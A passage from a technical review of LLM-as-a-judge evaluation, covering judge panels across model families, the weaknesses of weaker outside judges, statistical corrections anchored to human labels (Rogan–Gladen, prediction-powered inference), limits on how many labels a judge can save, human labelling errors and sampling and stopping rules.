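Limiting a panel to one judge per family is therefore a reasonable guard against favouritism, but it doesn't reliably make the judges' errors independent. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 votes, less than the average of 2.09 for all panels of seven. Adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding one from a family already on the panel only when its errors correlate less with those of the existing members. Evaluators need to measure that correlation on labelled examples.

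### Outside judges that are weaker

A developer with a leading model may find only weaker judges outside its own model family. A weak judge can miss errors that a strong judge from the developer's own family would catch. In the earlier example, the related grader missed fewer errors even though it was more correlated with the evaluated model.

How much this matters depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most in mathematics and in logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where a checker can verify a solution without being able to find it. It helped less on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. So a weaker outside judge is easier to justify for a proof or a puzzle than for specialist medical advice.

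Weaker judges can also improve a panel. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members. In all eight cases they tested, some replacement raised both accuracy and a measure of how varied the judges' errors were. In one panel of five, they replaced the judges ranked first and fourth with those ranked 30th and last of 32, and accuracy rose by 0.25 points. The stronger judges had largely duplicated each other's mistakes. When Li and colleagues chose replacements to vary the errors as much as possible, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. These gains are probably optimistic because they chose and tested the panels on the same items.

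None of this makes a weak judge adequate on its own. A developer should compare the candidate judges' error rates on labelled outputs from the evaluated model, and prefer a strong relative if it lets through fewer errors. The developer would still need to correct the relative's scores for any favouritism.

### Families that are not separate

Models from different companies may not have been trained independently. Kuai and colleagues found linked errors among recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the preference-leakage experiments showed that a judge's preferences can pass through an intermediate model. The families in the study by Lu and colleagues also overlap. Its DeepSeek models have at most 72 billion parameters, so they must be the small versions of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs.

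Two model families can be partly separate, and evaluators can measure how separate they are. Lu and colleagues compared the text of different models' solutions and found that, even across families, the more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted and the smaller the gain from checking. Part of this may reflect ability, since strong models tend to write similar solutions and make subtler mistakes. But a developer can still use such a measure, together with error correlations, to reject a judge from another family that is too similar to the model it grades.

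Measurements can't reveal where a similarity came from, and error correlations require labels. A developer could help settle the question by disclosing:

- the base model, and any other models whose answers, preference labels or scores it used in training, with rough amounts
- the models that wrote the judge's rubric, reference answers and few-shot examples
- whether it used the judge or a relative of the judge to train the evaluated model or to choose between versions of it
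- every judge's verdict on every answer

The first three items can show that a judge and a model are connected, but not that they are independent, because a developer may not know which models wrote some of the text it collected from the web. Outsiders can use the individual verdicts to recalculate the scores with any one family left out and, where labels exist, to measure the error correlations. Li and colleagues have published the votes of all 32 of their judges for this kind of reuse.

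## Anchoring judges to human labels

Judges from another model family can still be wrong, and collecting more of their verdicts won't show by how much. To measure the error, evaluators need a human anchor, a set of labels that people make independently of the judge and that evaluators use to check or correct its verdicts. The set can be small. A team might have a judge grade 10,000 answers, have people grade 200 of them, and use those 200 to estimate how far off the judge is on the rest.

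### Two ways to correct a score

One method measures the judge's error rates and works backwards from its reported score. Rearranging the earlier formula for the reported rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, developed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the running example, the judge accepts 95% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, so it reports a pass rate of 78.5% for a model whose answers are good 70% of the time. Suppose people label 200 of the model's answers and find 140 good and 60 bad, and the judge had accepted 133 of the good ones and 24 of the bad ones. Those counts give acceptance rates of 95% and 40%, and the corrected score is (0.785 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 70%.

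*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. The judge had a true positive rate of 87.1% and a false positive rate of 3.2%, so the correction lowers a raw figure of 5% to about 2% but leaves a raw figure of 20% at 20%. The paper prints the raw and corrected figures side by side.

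The other method, prediction-powered inference, skips the error rates and measures the average gap between people and judge directly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

corrected score = judge's pass rate on all answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled answers

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. In the labelled sample above, people passed 140 answers and the judge passed 157, so the average gap is −17/200, or −8.5 points. The corrected score is again 70%.

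Both methods land exactly on 70% only because the invented sample mirrors the model's answers perfectly. A real sample won't, so the methods also differ in precision. The table gives the 95% margin of error with 200 labels, assuming the judge grades so many answers that chance in its own pass rate is negligible:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Average of the human labels, ignoring the judge | ±6.4 points |
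| Error-rate correction | ±8.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±5.0 points |

The tuned version averages the prediction-powered estimate and the plain human average, weighted to minimise the variance (here with 0.68 on the prediction-powered estimate). The error-rate correction does worse than ignoring the judge, because dividing by 0.55 enlarges the chance errors in the measured rates.

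Lee and colleagues derived a condition for when their version of the error-rate correction beats human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met it. Even in the most favourable case, the condition requires a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers to be right at least 85% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini did meet the condition on AlpacaEval, where the judge's task is easier.

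### Labels from an older model

An apparent advantage of the error-rate correction is that the labels could come from a different model's answers, so a developer could measure the judge once and reuse the result for every release. Lee and colleagues say their method stays unbiased under "distribution shift", when the labelled answers differ from the ones being scored, and that prediction-powered inference does not.

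Their proof assumes that the judge accepts the same share of good answers and the same share of bad answers in both sets. Only the proportion of good answers may change. The running example shows how much depends on this:

| Source of the 200 labelled answers | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| The new model | 70% | 70% |
| An older model, 50% good, same error rates | 70% | 61% |
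| An older model, 70% good, FPR of 20% | 78% | 76% |

Lee and colleagues analyse the case in the second row, and their method handles it. The third row is the case described earlier, in which a new model's mistakes are harder to spot. There the correction removes only half a point of the 8.5-point error.

It also makes the comparison between the two models worse. Correcting with the old error rates gives 70% for the older model and 78% for the newer one, so the false improvement grows from six points in the raw scores to eight. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that any method that shares one calibration between models amplifies the mismatch in this way, because it divides the mismatch by TPR − FPR, which is 0.75 here.

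The damage is much greater with a poor judge. The same paper compares two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw verdicts from Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Sharing the error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. Prediction-powered inference with labelled answers from each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about ten too many. The estimate was similarly high with a second judge, so the labelled questions may have been unrepresentative by chance.

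*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested the assumption that a judge's error rates are stable, using 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. In these submissions, different models tried to fix reported bugs, and a fix counted as working if it passed the project's own tests. Three judges read the fixes for 250 bugs without seeing the test results. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 2% of one agent's failed fixes and 69% of another's. Among failed fixes for the same bug, all three judges accepted those from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half.

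Li then compared the judges' and the tests' estimates of the difference between successive versions, using 20 pairs. The two estimates differed by an average of 3.8 points with raw scores, and by 19.5 points when Li corrected the new version's score with the judges' error rates on the old version. The median rates for Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the judges, imply a TPR − FPR of only about 0.25, so the correction would multiply any mismatch in error rates between versions by about four. It also multiplies chance errors in the measured rates, so not all of the 19.5 points comes from real changes in the judges' accuracy.

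A judge can have different error rates for different agents even when it doesn't know which agent it is grading. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies a judge whose accuracy depends only on features of the agent's work, such as its length, so its error rates differ between agents that produce different kinds of work. In a partly simulated test with four agents, a correction that used the exact average error rates from the calibration data was still off by as much as 24.5 points, and it never recovered the right ranking in 250 runs. Labelling a random sample of each agent's own work kept the bias below 0.3 points.

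A developer can check whether old error rates still apply before using them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) includes such a check in its calibration method and withholds the correction when the check fails. But the check requires human labels on the new model's outputs, which reduces the savings from reusing old labels.

### Why a judge saves so few labels

How much a judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels on the model being scored. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can make n randomly chosen human labels more precise than

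n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels without a judge, however many verdicts the judge supplies. In the running example ρ is 0.61 and ρ² is 0.376, so 200 labels do the work of about 320. Another million verdicts wouldn't change that, because the remaining uncertainty is about the judge's bias, and only human labels can reduce it.

Their main theorem concerns models at least as good as the judge. If the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives good answers, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. The second condition means that the judge makes at least as many errors as there are bad answers. For example, suppose a model gives 90 good answers in 100, and the judge accepts 85 of the good ones and 5 of the 10 bad ones. The judge agrees with the labels 90% of the time, but ρ² is only 0.20, and 200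 labels combined with the judge give the same precision as about 250 labels alone.

The theorem doesn't apply to the running example, where agreement is 84.5% and only 70% of the answers are good, but the saving there is still below a factor of two. The saving can be much larger when the judge is far better at grading than the model is at answering. If a judge were right about 96% of the good answers and 96% of the bad ones, the accuracy Claude Opus 4.6 reached on JudgeBench, 200 human labels on answers from a model that is right 70% of the time would give as precise an estimate as about 1,100 labels without the judge. The theorem therefore restricts the saving most for the newest models, unless the task is much easier to check than to do.

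A judge that often agrees with human labels doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed, because the agreement can come from chance. If 95% of a model's answers are good and the judge accepts a random 95% of them, it will agree with the human labels 90.5% of the time and report the correct score, but its verdicts won't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with agreement r can overestimate or underestimate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. At 84.5% agreement, two models would have to differ by 31 points before the judge was guaranteed to rank them correctly.

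A judge's own errors can even reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are right on 80. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 others, so its true accuracy is 85%. Model B is right on those 80 and 15 others, so its true accuracy is 95%. When a model and the judge are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they have given the same answer, and the judge marks it correct. This happens on 15 questions for A and 5 for B, so the judge scores A at 95% and B at 85%.

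Dorner and colleagues illustrated this on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, by using GPT-4's answers to grade Claude Sonnet and several made-up models, which they created by correcting some of Sonnet's mistakes. In a more realistic version, Llama 3 70B graded the ten best models of mid-2024 and scrambled their ranking without fully reversing it. They also calculated the largest possible saving for real pairs of judges and models. On MMLU, it stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the saving came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little.

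Comparing two versions of a model usually saves less than scoring one. The versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so most tasks reveal nothing about the difference. Under some simplifying assumptions, Li derives

gain for a comparison = gain for one score × (1 − r) / (1 − rₑ)

where the gain is the saving factor minus 1, r is the correlation between the two versions' outcomes, and rₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If r were 0.5 and rₑ were 0.2 in the running example, the gain would fall from 0.60 to 0.38, and 200 labelled tasks would do the work of about 275. In the software experiment, with 80 labelled tasks, the judges narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%. About 11% more labels would have done the same.

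### Accepting some bias

The limit on savings applies only to unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little possible bias in exchange for more precision. Their method finds the true rate, TPR and FPR that best fit the human labels and the judge's verdicts together, while keeping TPR and FPR within set bounds.

The bounds could come from outside knowledge of the judge, but in their experiments Shen and colleagues estimate them from the human labels, as ranges with a 75% chance of containing each rate. For the 200 labels in the running example, the FPR would have to lie between about 33% and 47%, and the TPR between about 92% and 97%. The ranges shrink with more labels.

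Bounding the judge's error rates rules out implausible values that a small sample might otherwise suggest. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that handles answers separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. But the method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same model. If the judge's false positive rate was 20% on an older model's answers but is 40% on the new model's, bounds based on the older model would probably exclude the true rate, and the estimate would be wrong.

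### Errors in the human labels

All these methods correct the judge towards the labels, so they inherit any flaws in the labels. People often disagree. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 20 graduate students compare pairs of answers to 50 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted in 14.5% of easy pairs, where the answers came from models of very different ability, and in 33.2% of hard pairs, where one model had written both answers.

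The best model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was inconsistent on 7.2% and 25.0% of pairs, but these rates can't be fairly compared with the human ones. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so the human rates include disagreement between people, whereas the same model judged both orders.

Feng and colleagues also found that judges became more consistent when they first wrote a rubric for each question and applied it to every pair. Reversals fell by 16.1%, and contradictions across a whole set of answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell by 11.0%. The verdicts may not have become more correct, since a consistent judge can still be biased. Across 13 models, the more consistent ones tended to make fewer errors against existing labels, but this may be because capable models are usually both consistent and accurate. Making a given judge more consistent doesn't necessarily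 make it more accurate.

Random mistakes by annotators pull a corrected score towards 50%. In a set of web-agent tasks that Li reanalysed, two experts agreed on 89.3% of the cases they both labelled. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, each was wrong about 6% of the time. Labels with that error rate would turn a true rate of 70% into about 68%. Collecting more labels won't remove this bias, but it is modest and similar for models of similar quality.

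Human labeling mistakes are worse when they depend on the model. Li cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model on human feedback can make people accept more of its wrong answers. Suppose people accept every good answer, 10% of an older model's bad answers and 20% of a newer model's. If both models give good answers 70% of the time, the human labels will show 73% and 76%, and no correction of the judge can remove the difference. The style of a model's answers can also change what people ask for, as with the dietitians who wrote criteria about formatting only after reading chatbot answers.

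An annotator who consults an AI model brings the judge's opinion into the labels directly. If annotators copied the judge's verdict on a quarter of the answers in the running example, the corrected score would be 72.1%, because a quarter of the judge's 8.5-point error would remain. Agreement between judge and labels would rise from 84.5% to 88.4%, so the copying would also make the judge look better. If the annotators used a different model, the damage would depend on how many errors it shared with the judge. The code benchmark with mostly model-written labels is an extreme case of this problem.

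*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for evaluating an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Experts would grade independently and never see the judges' scores, which is a sensible precaution. A judge would pass if its agreement with the experts was statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. The team hasn't yet carried out this stage. With few labels, a poor judge could pass because it is hard to detect any difference.

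### Answers that a program can check

A program that can check the answer avoids most of these problems. A software test isn't affected by fatigue or a confident tone, and it costs almost nothing to repeat. DeShong and colleagues recommend using code instead of a judge for any check with a known answer. Programs can also supply known answers like the few that kept a self-trained model stable.

In Li's software experiment, where tests served as the anchor, one change to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate on the tests by 0.4 points. GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol judged the same change to be an improvement of 8.0 and 9.6 points, respectively, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Across the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, the judges reported eight improvements that the tests could not confirm. The tests did not show that these improvements were false,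 and the test estimates were also positive in six of the eight cases.

However, a program checks only what it was written to check. In a customer-service benchmark, one agent scored nine points higher than another on the automatic reward, but one judge reversed the ranking because it penalised a procedural habit that the reward did not measure. If the habit matters to customers, the judge's ranking may be the better one. Li also treats the software tests as an imperfect reference, and human review of the disputed fixes is still to come. Rule-based checks can also be too strict. In the web-agent benchmark, they tended to underestimate success, while model judges overestimated it.

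Error rates measured on checkable tasks may not carry over to other tasks. A judge that catches 95% of wrong sums may still miss most bad medical advice. Answers that a program can check are therefore most useful for tracking how a judge's accuracy changes from one model version to the next, and people still need to label open-ended answers.

### Which outputs to label, how many and how often

People should label a random sample of outputs from the model being scored. Labelling only the answers that the judge rejects would miss the bad answers it accepts. Ameur and colleagues suggest giving an output a higher chance of selection when its quality is harder to predict. If m is the predicted chance that the output is good, its chance of selection should be proportional to √(m(1 − m)). Each labelled output is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so one with a 5% chance counts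 as 20 outputs.

The judge's verdict alone may not justify such a scheme. In the running example, 85% of accepted answers are good and 84% of rejected answers are bad, so an answer's quality is almost equally uncertain in both groups. Other information, such as answer length, can help more. If short answers are good 98% of the time and long ones 60%, the long ones should be about 3.5 times as likely to be selected. Even so, the benefit is small. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, a plain random sample had a variance only about 8% higher than the ideal scheme.

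Every output should have some minimum chance of being selected for labelling, because statistics can't make up for a group that nobody labels. In one example, 20% of an agent's work had no usable labels. Without further assumptions, the data could show only that the agent's success rate was between 44.5% and 64.5%. Extrapolating from the labelled groups gave an estimate of 43.1%, which was below that range. The true rate was 52.5%.

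The number of labels needed depends mostly on the size of the difference a team wants to detect. With the judge from the running example, a margin of ±5 points takes about 200 labels, and ±2 points takes about 1,260. Feng and colleagues' students needed 10.4 minutes for each hard comparison, and at that pace 1,260 labels would take around 220 hours. Teams comparing two versions should label both versions' outputs on the same tasks. In Li's simulated audits of web agents, 95% intervals from samples of 20 tasks were too narrow and contained the true value only 90% of the time. With samples of 40 or more, the rate was close to 95%.

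Measuring rare failures takes far more human labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that when few items break a rule, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the real violations, and that measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many human-checked harmless items. Estimating a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 of them. When the false-alarm rate is far below the reported violation rate, the paper favors monitoring the judge's error rates over correcting every score.

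People need to label new outputs when the evaluated model changes, but not when only the judge changes, because a new judge can grade the outputs already labelled. Many teams rerun their judge on a fixed set of labelled outputs to check that it hasn't changed. As Li notes, this can't detect a problem that comes from the new model's outputs, which the judge can misgrade even if its verdicts on the old set stay the same.

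Teams also need to decide in advance when to stop labelling. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for checking the result after every few labels and stopping once the interval looks decisive. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated a 95% interval after every output in 200 simulated audits, it contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of them. A confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5%. Its guarantee holds only while the evaluated model stays the same, so each update to the model needs a fresh audit.
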